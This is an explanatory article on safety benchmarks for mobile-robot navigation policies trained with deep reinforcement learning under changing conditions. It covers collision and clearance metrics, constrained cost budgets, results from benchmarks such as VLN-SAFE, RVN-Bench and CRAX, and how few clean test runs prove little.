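# Safety benchmarks for robot navigation with deep reinforcement learning under changing conditions

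## How a robot learns to steer, and what can change around it

A safety benchmark for robot navigation is a standard task, simulated or physical, on which researchers measure how often a mobile robot reaches a target and how often it hits something on the way. Many of these robots learn to steer through deep reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation. A neural network issues commands, and the simulator scores each outcome with a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make commands that lead to higher rewards more likely. The trained network, which turns sensor readings into steering commands, is called the *policy*.

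In *mapless navigation*, the policy steers to a target without a map, using local sensor readings and the target's direction and distance. *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described an early planner of this kind, and researchers have since trained policies for wheeled robots, legged robots, boats and underwater vehicles. The approach is appealing largely because nobody has to survey the place first. However, the policy learns under one set of conditions and works under another. If a current sets in, someone moves the furniture or a propeller wears down, a command that was safe throughout training may no longer be safe.

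### One control cycle

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained policies for a small two-propeller boat that monitors water quality. Ten times a second, the boat goes through the following steps:

1. A lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object along each of several beams, delivers 15 distances from the half-circle ahead. GPS and compass supply what the boat needs to work out the target's distance and direction.
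2. These 17 numbers pass through the network, which has two layers of 64 units and, between them, a memory layer of 32 units that carries information over from earlier cycles.
3. A motor command comes out. In one version the network has seven outputs, each standing for a power setting of the two motors (three turn left, one goes straight, three turn right), and the boat carries out the setting with the highest output. In another version two outputs set the two motor speeds directly.
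4. During training, the simulator pays a reward of $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$, where $d$ is the distance to the target. Reaching the target earns 1. A crash costs 1 and ends the episode, that is, the attempt.

Over a whole episode, the progress rewards add up to the starting distance to the goal minus the final distance. Since only contact is penalised, a path that passes five centimetres from a rock earns about as much reward as one that leaves two metres of clearance (the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle).

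Other designers choose different rewards and penalties. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, deduct a little whenever the shortest lidar reading falls below a threshold, so the robot is penalized for near misses too. Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (2024), in *Aquatic Navigation*, first gave an underwater robot a reward of 500 for reaching the end of a cave and deducted 0.01 for a collision, the same as for each time step. They later added a penalty of up to 0.6 per step for being close to the walls. Two policies can therefore both have "learned to avoid collisions" even though they were trained with very different collision penalties.

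### Learning from the reward

Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten commands a second, a crash ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Value-based algorithms estimate the return from each available command, and the robot takes the command with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) makes these estimates with a neural network. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the command just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the new state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the result upwards. If $m$ commands are equally good and the errors are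 uniformly random between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. For a boat with seven commands, that is 0.75, or three quarters of its crash penalty.

Their remedy, Double DQN (DDQN), lets the current network choose the command and an older copy of that network estimate its value. The two networks are not fully independent, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines Double DQN with five other extensions, such as replaying instructive experiences more often and estimating a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. The resulting agent still picks the command with the highest mean return, so it can choose one that does well on average but in rare cases leads to a crash.

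Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It raises the probability of commands that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit how much each update can gain by moving far from the old policy. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of a command divided by the old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ is how much better than expected the command turned out, PPO maximises the average of

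$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39. Marchesini and colleagues used Rainbow for the boat with seven commands and PPO for the boat with continuous motor speeds.

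### Three decision processes

The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process*. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. For mapless navigation, *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) defines the state as the lidar readings, the target's relative position and the robot's forward and turning speeds, and the action as a pair of commanded speeds.

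A single reward forces the designer to trade crashes against progress. The *constrained* Markov decision process keeps them apart by adding a cost function $\mathcal{C}$ with $m$ components, which records unsafe events, and a budget $d_j$ for each component. The policy maximises its return subject to

$$V_\pi^{\mathcal{C}_j}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathcal{C}_j(s_i, a_i)\Big] \le d_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, m,$$

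from every starting state $s$. The budget limits an expectation. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode. A budget of 0.1 then permits a crash in one episode out of ten, and in somewhat more than that if the crashes come late, because discounting shrinks them. A policy can respect its budget perfectly and still sink the boat now and then.

Both processes assume that $p$ does not change. For example, a boat of negligible width heads north at 1 m/s, parallel to a long rock face 0.5 m to its east. In still water, the gap stays at 0.5 m. A current of 0.3 m/s to the east would push the boat into the rock after about 1.7 seconds, even though the first lidar reading, the target and the command are the same in both cases. The boat would have to point about 17 degrees west of north to stay on course.

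Corsi and colleagues did nearly the same thing in a simulated cave. They steered an underwater vehicle by hand along a clean path with no water forces, then replayed the same commands on a second vehicle in a current. The second vehicle hit the walls three times. A replay is harsher than the real situation, since a policy gets a fresh reading every cycle and can correct itself, but it isolates the current's effect well because the commands don't change.

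Coursey and colleagues handle such cases with a *non-stationary constrained* Markov decision process,

$$\big(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \{p^{(\tau)}\}, \{r^{(\tau)}\}, \{\mathcal{C}^{(\tau)}\}, \{d^{(\tau)}\}\big),$$

in which transitions, rewards, costs and budgets all depend on the current condition $\tau$. For the boat, still water and the eastward current are two values of $\tau$ with different transitions. A stretch of river with swimmers in it might have the same transitions and a tighter budget. Under condition $\tau$ the policy should maximise its return $V_\pi^{(\tau)}$ subject to

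$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \ge V_{\pi_\kappa^*}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier condition } \kappa,$$

where $\pi_\kappa^*$ is the best policy found for $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ is here a tolerance for lost performance. It must also stay within the cost budgets of the current condition and of all the earlier ones.

The definition is broad, but the paper studies only cases in which conditions change abruptly and the robot learns of each change when it happens. This excludes tides, which change gradually and without any signal to the robot. The list of things that depend on $\tau$ also omits the sensors.

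### What changes, and when

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the sensors among the elements that can change. It uses the term *scope* of non-stationarity for the set of elements that vary, which can include states, actions, rewards, transitions and the function that produces observations. For a navigating robot, asking where a change comes from is more practical.

The obvious source of change is the surroundings, including currents, waves, pedestrians and the arrangement of obstacles. When only the obstacles are rearranged, the boat still moves the same way in response to each command, unlike in a new current. But it can no longer rely on the same sensor readings to predict the same outcomes, and a gap that led to the target in every training map may now lead into a dead end.

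Changes in platform dynamics, the way the robot's body responds to a command, are harder to notice. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, note that a velocity command passes through a low-level controller, so the resulting motion depends on motor response, delay and the commands just before it. They trained one policy with a simulator's standard motion model and another with a model fitted to recordings of a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In physical tests in two indoor scenes, the first policy reached the goal without collision in 4 of 20 runs and the second in all 20. The second policy also received a short history of its own velocities, so these tests alone don't show that the fitted model caused the whole difference.

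*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) stresses that a robot's perception can go wrong while the physics stays the same. For example, a lidar that reads 20 cm too long makes every rock look farther away than it is. Qian and colleagues report a case with a mismatch only in sensing. They kept the fitted motion model and changed only how the training simulator produced the velocity signal that the policy receives. Success fell from 81.67% to 53% in 300 simulated test runs per policy without a global path planner.

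The timing of a change matters as much as its source. A condition may be fixed but unknown during a run, such as the weight of the cargo. It may drift within a run, as a tide does. Or it may switch between runs, for example when a technician replaces a motor overnight. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, also sorts changes by component and timing, and adds a third criterion, the evidence the agent gets about the change. It warns against treating success on one combination as evidence for another. For example, a robot that copes with an announced switch may still fail to detect an unannounced drift.

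### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A *frozen policy* is one whose weights no longer change once it is tested or deployed. Both policies on the four-legged robot were frozen. Freezing helps safety testing because the robot runs the same network that was tested. But the weights must already contain whatever the policy needs to handle a new condition.

A policy that keeps learning can acquire responses it did not learn in training, but this carries two risks. The policy has to try commands whose outcomes are uncertain, which could damage the robot. It can also lose performance on earlier conditions after learning under new ones, which is called *forgetting*. For example, a boat that learns to steer west against a current may later do the same in still water and hit an obstacle on that side. The condition on earlier returns in the non-stationary process is meant to rule this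 out, but Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally fail to prevent forgetting while respecting the safety limits.

A *recurrent* policy has an internal memory that it updates at every step, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes how such a policy can adapt to an unknown situation while its weights stay frozen. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of change the robot meets.

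### Hidden causes and memory

If the boat's state includes only the lidar reading and the target's position, the same state and action lead to two different outcomes, and the process looks non-stationary. Adding the current's velocity, $c$, to the state makes the transition probability $p(s' \mid s, c, a)$, which never changes. For example, a boat that points north in an eastward current of 0.3 m/s always drifts 0.3 m to the east per second. The rule was stationary all along, but the policy lacked one of the rule's inputs. *Forager* (2026), a testbed for continual learning, treats changing rewards the same way. It classes them as a form of partial observability (some of what determines the outcome is hidden) because the agent cannot observe what drives the change.

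A hidden cause often shows up in how sensor readings change over time. In the current, the gap to the rock shrinks from 50 to 47 cm in a tenth of a second, although the boat is pointing straight north. A single reading of 47 cm would not reveal the current, since a boat in still water could have started there. The two readings and the command between them together show a sideways drift of 0.3 m/s. If the lidar has an error of a few centimetres, detecting the drift takes perhaps half a second of readings, which still leaves the boat 35 cm from the rock.

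This is the argument for giving networks memory. Marchesini and colleagues added a memory layer to their boat's network because they regarded its surroundings as non-stationary. A simpler method is to feed the network the last few readings together, as *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a farm robot. A more explicit method is to keep updating a belief about the hidden condition and give it to the policy as an extra input. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) does this, assuming that the condition holds steady for a stretch and then jumps. *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters* (2022) reports the argument that hidden causes that stay constant during a run are easier to infer than hidden variables in general.

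Memory has raised success rates in tests, but the gain depends on what else the policy receives. Jestel and colleagues compared a network that received the last three lidar scans with one that had a recurrent memory. Average success over four types of simulated map rose from 90.2% to 93.5% with recurrent memory. Most of the gain came in mazes (70.3% to 81.0%), where a record of the dead end just visited is useful. When the networks also received directions along a planned path, memory no longer helped (98.9% without it, 98.3% with it). In the tests by Qian and colleagues, removing the velocity history from the complete system lowered success by 8 to 11 percentage points. For policies trained on the simulator's standard motion model, the same history sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This fits the idea that memory helps only if the training simulator contains the effect that the memory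 is meant to detect, though differences of a few points could also come from chance variation between training runs.

There are situations in which memory cannot help:

- The cause leaves no trace in time. A wave that shoves the boat half a metre in one go gives no earlier readings to learn from.
- Training never varied the cause. A network that has only known still water has had no reason to connect a shrinking gap with a correction to the west.
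- The robot lacks the power to respond. A boat that makes 1 m/s cannot hold its position against a current of 1.2 m/s, however well it has estimated it.
- The cause follows no stable rule of its own. Counting it as part of the state restores stationarity only if the way it evolves is itself fixed, and slow wear that takes the robot somewhere new every month gives the network no repeated pattern.

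*Adaptive World Models* (2024) accepts that slowly changing, unobserved tasks can in theory count as part of the hidden state, but cautions that a hidden state without built-in structure may make it harder to learn to adapt from limited data.

### Training over many settings

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many simulated settings by drawing new values for friction, delay, current or obstacle layout as training goes on. *RangeNav* (2026) trains a recurrent lidar policy this way, randomising terrain, dynamics, sensing, actuation, delays and disturbances.

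Randomisation works better when the robot has memory. Suppose the boat trains in currents anywhere between 0.3 m/s west and 0.3 m/s east. Without memory, it has to allow for the worst current at every rock, so it stays far away even in still water. Memory lets it work out which current it is in and pass close when that is safe.

Jestel and colleagues measured how much training on varied obstacle layouts helps. A policy trained only on scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that type but only 3.3% of mazes, where it mostly drove straight into the walls. A policy trained on all four map types succeeded on 76.7% of mazes and 91.5% of maps on average. The test maps were new but came from the same four generators as the training maps, so the 91.5% average measures performance within the randomised range. In a physical maze-like course, the policy trained on all four types drove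 into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

Randomisation also requires someone to choose the ranges. If the currents in training stop at 0.3 m/s, training doesn't ensure that the boat will behave well at 0.5 m/s. Widening every range to be safe can make a policy without memory so cautious that it hardly moves. Qian and colleagues instead fitted the simulator to one particular robot. The policy therefore trains on an accurate model of the robot as it was on the day of the recordings, but gets no practice with the changes that a worn joint or a heavier load may cause later.

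## What is counted: collisions, costs and distances

To find out whether a trained policy is safe, researchers let it drive many episodes and reduce the logs to a few numbers. These numbers depend on the scoring rules as well as on the driving. Suppose the small boat covers 100 m in 100 seconds, or 1,000 control steps. After 40 m it scrapes a rock for 5 steps, after 70 m it leans on a jetty for 15 steps, and then it reaches its target. Three common rules score this run as follows:

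| Rule | Success | Collisions | Steps in contact | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final position decides success | yes | 2 | 2% | 20 |
| Success requires a run without contact | no | 2 | 2% | 20 |
| The first contact ends the run | no | 1 | 0.25% | 25 |

Under the last rule there are fewer collisions but more of them per kilometre, because the run stops after 40 m.

### Success rate

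The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. The definition of success varies between benchmarks, so a rate is hard to interpret without it. *TANGO* (2026), which tests a humanoid robot in cluttered scenes, requires only that the robot stops within 3 m of the target, and reports collisions separately. *UrbanVerse* (2025), a set of simulated streets, counts only runs without a collision as successes. *TASC* (2026), which trains a service robot to move through crowds, also rules out contact and sets a limit of 20 seconds.

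*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports two success rates side by side:

$$TSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n S_n, \qquad CFSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n S_n^{cf}.$$

$N$ is the number of planned tasks. $S_n$ is 1 if the robot completes task $n$, and $S_n^{cf}$ is 1 only if it does so without touching the obstacle. The difference between the two rates is the share of tasks the robot completed with contact. $1 - CFSR$ also includes tasks where the robot got lost without touching anything, so it is not the collision rate.

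Both rates count an episode as failed whether the boat sinks or runs out of time in open water, so they don't distinguish between kinds of failure.

### Collisions per episode, step and kilometre

The collision rate per episode is usually the share of episodes with at least one collision, $N_{\text{collision}}/N_{\text{total}}$, as in *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of navigation in crowds. An episode with one graze therefore counts the same as an episode with ten crashes. The rate also depends on route length, because a longer route gives the robot more chances to hit something.

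*NavVerse* (2026), a simulator for routes that lead from indoors to outdoors, counts contact per time step:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is touching an obstacle at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. This separates a graze from a robot that stays wedged against a wall, but waiting improves the score. If the boat idles in open water for another 1,000 steps before it sets off, its contact rate falls from 2% to 1%. Collisions per kilometre remove the benefit of waiting, though a robot can still improve its score by driving detours through open space.

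A robot can also avoid collisions by not finishing its task. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested simulated cars in 2,000 overtaking runs per method. A car trained with their method, COX-Q, collided in 99 runs and never timed out, while a car trained with a competing method collided in 97 runs and timed out in 887. Excluding timeouts, the collision rate was 5.0% for COX-Q and 8.7% for the competing method, a difference that the collision counts alone don't show.

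*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) counts collisions with people separately from collisions with obstacles, since a robot that avoids walls well may still hit people.

### Contact in successful runs

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured how often robots touch something during successful episodes. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, uses simulated homes in which an agent follows a written instruction such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, measured along the walkable floor, in at most 500 actions.

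The simulator keeps a map of the floor area that the agent's body can occupy. Pham and colleagues record a *collision step* whenever this map cuts a forward move short, and they group consecutive collision steps into one *collision event*. A success with at least one collision step is a *dirty success*, and their main statistic is the dirty-success rate:

$$DSR = \Pr[\text{contact} \mid \text{success}] = \frac{\text{dirty successes}}{\text{successful episodes}}.$$

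Six published agents, with frozen policies, ran the same 1,839 episodes under two collision rules. With *sliding*, the usual setting, an agent that walks into a wall glides along it. With *blocking*, the agent stays where it was before the move. Contact does not end the episode under either rule.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Dirty successes, sliding | Contact-free success, sliding | Success, blocking |
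|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

The dirty-success column shows a share of successes, while the contact-free column shows a share of all episodes. OmniNav has the highest success rate but ranks fourth when only contact-free successes count.

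In the median dirty success, the first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, depending on the agent, so the contacts were not just bumps on arrival. Failed episodes accounted for between 58% and 99% of all collision steps. A collision rate pooled over all episodes therefore mostly reflects the failures and can obscure how often successes were dirty.

Blocking agents on contact, instead of letting them slide along obstacles, lowered every agent's success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Between 44% and 91% of the runs that had succeeded with contact under sliding now failed, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had succeeded without contact. Sliding had carried many agents past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them. Among the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed, only three stated whether they used sliding or blocking.

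The method of detecting contact mattered just as much. Some programs record a collision when a forward command moves the agent by less than 0.1 mm. An agent that slides along a wall keeps moving, so when sliding was allowed, this test missed 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact. The test would have given ETP-R1 a measured dirty-success rate of 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

A change that reduces collision steps can increase collision events. Pham and colleagues added a guard that stops a forward move if a depth camera shows an obstacle or if the same move has just failed. With blocking, the guard cut ETPNav's collision steps from 21.1 to 3.0 per episode, but its collision events rose from 2.15 to 2.51. The agent made several brief contacts instead of pressing against one wall for a long time.

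For a collision, VLN-SAFE records only that the floor map shortened the agent's move. It does not measure force, speed or damage, and it includes no moving people or objects. Its dirty-success rates therefore show how often these agents touched the edge of the free space, but not how often a physical robot would hurt somebody.

### Contact that ends the run

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ends an episode when the robot first collides with something or fails to reach a goal in time. The robot moves through simulated homes with a colour camera and the relative position of its goal, but no map. It has to reach up to 32 goals in a row, each 4 to 8 m away along the floor, and must stop within 36 cm of each one before the next appears.

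The benchmark has 800 homes for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, with 20 episodes in each test home. It reports the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the first goal, the average number of goals it reaches, and collisions per kilometre.

One of the methods tested, DD-PPO, is a version of PPO that spreads training over several processors. It reached the first goal in 88.6% of test episodes and 13.9 goals on average, with 8.7 collisions per kilometre. Adding a network that estimates depth from the colour image improved these figures to 92.8%, 20.8 goals and 3.6 collisions per kilometre, or about one collision every 280 m. Lee and colleagues point out that DD-PPO had been almost perfect in earlier simulated tasks that ignored collisions.

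The string of goals also gives a clue about where the failures occur. If every goal carried the same independent 92.8% chance, the better policy would reach

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} 0.928^k \approx 11.7$$

goals on average. It reached 20.8. The likely reason is that homes and starting points differ: the policy goes on for a long time in easy episodes and fails early in hard ones. Later goals may also be easier than the first, since the robot sets off from a place that it has just reached safely.

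Lee and colleagues also tried PPO-Lagrangian, a method with a separate cost. Each collision added 1 to the cost, and the limit on the expected cost was 0.0001. The trained agent still collided 15.7 times per kilometre in its own training homes, compared with 15.6 for ordinary PPO. A strict limit evidently does not guarantee that training will find a policy that meets it.

A physical test used another type of policy, NoMaD-PointGoal, on a wheeled Jackal robot for 20 episodes of up to five goals in offices and a house. This policy learned by imitating example routes, without reinforcement learning. When trained only on simulated data, it had 31.0 collisions per kilometre in unseen simulated homes and 196.4 on the physical robot. Adding real recordings to the training data raised success at the first goal from 60% to 75%, a difference of only three episodes out of 20.

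RVN-Bench contains only static obstacles, and its simulated robot moves exactly as commanded unless something blocks it. Each run ends at the first contact, which makes the test strict but doesn't show whether the robot would have freed itself or hit something else.

### Near misses

A robot that never touches anything may have passed every rock with a centimetre to spare. The simplest measure of this is the *minimum clearance*, the smallest distance to any obstacle during an episode. *CoCoNav* averages it over all $N$ episodes, for distances to pedestrians:

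$$MD = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_k,$$

where $D_k$ is the minimum distance in episode $k$. The average can hide the dangerous episodes. One pass at 1.9 m and one at 0.1 m average 1 m, as do two passes at 1 m.

*Mean clearance* is the distance to the nearest obstacle averaged over all time steps, so a few dangerous moments have little effect on it. If a boat is 10 m from the nearest rock for 100 seconds and 5 cm from it for one second, its mean clearance is 9.9 m.

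Averaging clearance only over trials without a collision can make a worse policy appear to keep a greater distance from obstacles. *CoFL* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written directions, averages minimum clearance this way, and reports how deeply the robot's outline overlapped an obstacle only for trials with a collision. Suppose one policy's minimum clearances in four trials are 60, 60, 60 and 10 cm, an average of 47.5 cm. A second policy matches it in the first three trials but hits an obstacle in the fourth, so its average is 60 cm. *CoFL* also reports the collision rate, without which its clearance figure would be misleading.

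Distance alone ignores speed. *Time to collision* divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{\text{closing}}}, \qquad v_{\text{closing}} > 0.$$

The boat's initial clearance from the rock face is 0.5 m with or without the eastward current, but there is a time to collision (1.7 seconds) only with the current.

Time to collision is calculated on the assumption that the boat and the obstacle keep their present speed and direction. A boat running parallel to a rock therefore looks perfectly safe, even if one wrong turn would make it hit the rock. The formula also gives 5 seconds both for a boat 5 m away approaching at 1 m/s and for one 5 cm away approaching at 1 cm/s. For these reasons, a benchmark should report clearance along with time to collision.

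### People's space

People may mind a robot that comes close without touching them. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists comfort as a principle of its own beside safety, and researchers measure intrusion in several ways:

- *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* gives the share of the robot's path on which it stays more than 0.5 m from everybody.
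- *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) gives the average time that the robot spends inside pedestrians' comfortable space, a circle whose radius the tester chooses.
- *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, splits the time between four zones around a person (intimate, personal, social and public) and adds the average minimum distance to the closest person.

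The result can depend on the radius chosen. In a simulated case in *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), a robot overtakes a pedestrian who cannot see it. The robot gets 100% credit for avoiding the collision, but only 64% when the pedestrian's personal space, about 1 m, is included. A comfortable distance also depends on place and culture, as the 2022 paper on social conformity notes, so a score from one setting may not apply in another. None of these measures records whether the person was bothered.

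### A separate cost signal

All the measures so far describe a robot after training. The cost signal of the constrained decision process can also guide training, with a limit $d$ on the average total cost per episode.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made this a shared benchmark, with a suite of simulated tasks for measuring whether robots respect safety constraints while they learn. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state such problems. Ji, Zhang and colleagues later published a larger suite on the same principle, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Its task names combine a robot, a task and a difficulty level, as in SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarGoal1, two of the tasks on which *SafeDreamer* (2023) tested its method.

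Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved such tasks onto graphics processors. On the three tasks they timed, CRAX simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX's basic navigation task is *Point Goal*. A small sphere moves around a walled arena, senses its surroundings with lidar and a compass, and collects goals. Each goal reappears somewhere else once the sphere reaches it. The reward is

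$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{dist}}(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \alpha_{\text{goal}}\, n_{\text{reached}},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal and $n_{\text{reached}}$ is the number of goals just reached. The arena contains two kinds of hazard. Solid ones block the way and cost $c_{\text{col}}$ for every step of contact. The sphere can drive through the others, and a round one of radius $r_i$ costs

$$c_{\text{prox}}\max\left(0,\ 1 - d_i/r_i\right)$$

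per step, where $d_i$ is the distance to its centre. The cost is zero at the edge and rises towards the middle.

The task has three difficulty levels. Level 1 has 12 hazards that the sphere can drive through. Level 2 has 8 drive-through hazards and 8 solid ones. Level 3 has 12 drive-through hazards and 8 solid ones, with cubes among the cylinders. The goals also get smaller with each level. The cost limit at every level is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. With both cost weights set to 1, the sphere would reach this limit after 25 steps of contact with a solid hazard, or after 50 steps halfway between the edge and the centre of a round drive-through hazard.

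Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500 million steps. The table gives average reward and cost for ordinary PPO, which is trained on reward alone, and for three constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that grows while the cost is above its limit. P3O raises a penalty in a similar way, and FOCOPS limits how much each update can change the policy.

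| Method | Level 1: reward / cost | Level 2: reward / cost | Level 3: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 25.7 / 192.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 18.8 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 64.1 / 23.4 | 56.0 / 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 73.3 / 24.6 | 63.6 / 26.6 |

On Level 1, the constrained methods cut the cost by three quarters and lost little or no reward. On the harder levels, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost budget but collected few goals. P3O and FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's reward on those levels, which is odd because PPO ignores cost and should therefore earn at least as much as they do. PPO's reward on the harder levels is therefore a poor estimate of what a policy that ignores cost could achieve.

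The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25, so PPO-Lagrangian passes Level 1 with 24.9 and FOCOPS fails with 25.1. The uncertainty on this task is around 5% of the mean, or about 1.2, so the gap of 0.2 is too small to separate the two methods. The learning algorithm's settings can matter more than the choice of method. On a related task, in which the sphere pushes a block, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81 at nearly the same cost, compared with a reward of 50 for FOCOPS.

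### Fixed physics

CRAX's levels vary the hazards and the goals, and in the block-pushing task the goal itself moves at Levels 2 and 3. Its main limitation for changing conditions is that no task described by Tomilin and colleagues changes friction, mass or the response to a command during or between episodes. Some Safety-Gymnasium tasks have moving hazards, according to Li and colleagues, but their platform dynamics are also fixed. A low cost in Point Goal is good evidence that a policy can weave between hazards, but not that it can handle a new current or a worn propeller.

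Benchmarks can include changing conditions. For example, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers add repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, measurements and inertia. However, the suite is designed to compare control methods in general and does not focus particularly on navigating around obstacles.

### Cost during training

A robot that learns in the real world can do damage long before its final test. Tomilin and colleagues measure this with the *cumulative violation*, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the budget during training, as a fraction of the budget:

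$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt.$$

$\hat{C}(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by an average of half the budget. Periods below the budget don't cancel periods above it.

On a task where a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself, although its final policy was well within the budget. P3O also learned faster on average than the other three methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared on this point. Faster learning may justify the overshoot when training is purely in simulation, but probably not when a boat learns on a river.

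Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their overtaking test. The COX-Q car and its competitor had almost the same number of collisions in testing, but during training the competitor collided or left the road 3,215 times, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. A benchmark for robots that keep learning after deployment also needs to measure how much they forget.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the boat completes 300 independent test runs without a collision. If its true collision rate per run is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

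$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

So the boat's true collision rate could still be about 1%. When no collisions occur, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The boat would need about 3,000 runs without a collision to lower that bound to 0.1%.

Physical tests usually have far fewer runs. Qian and colleagues' four-legged robot reached its goal without collision in all 20 runs with the better policy. By the same calculation, that policy's failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

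This bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten nearly identical runs on each of 30 maps, they contain little more information than 30 runs, and the bound is closer to 10%. The choice of episodes can also bias the rate. *TASC* simulates 10,000 crowds in parallel at each crowd size and counts only the first episode in each. Restarting finished episodes and counting every one completed before a time limit would overrepresent short episodes, including those that end early in a crash.

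The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 95% of runs take place in calm water, where the boat collides in 1% of them, and 5% in a strong current, where it collides in 40%. The overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295,$$

or 2.95%. This looks tolerable, but two thirds of all collisions happen in the strong current. If the share of strong-current runs rises to 30% in the spring, the same frozen policy will collide in 12.7% of its runs. Another policy that collides in 3.5% of runs in either condition would lose the comparison on the test average and be much safer in the spring.

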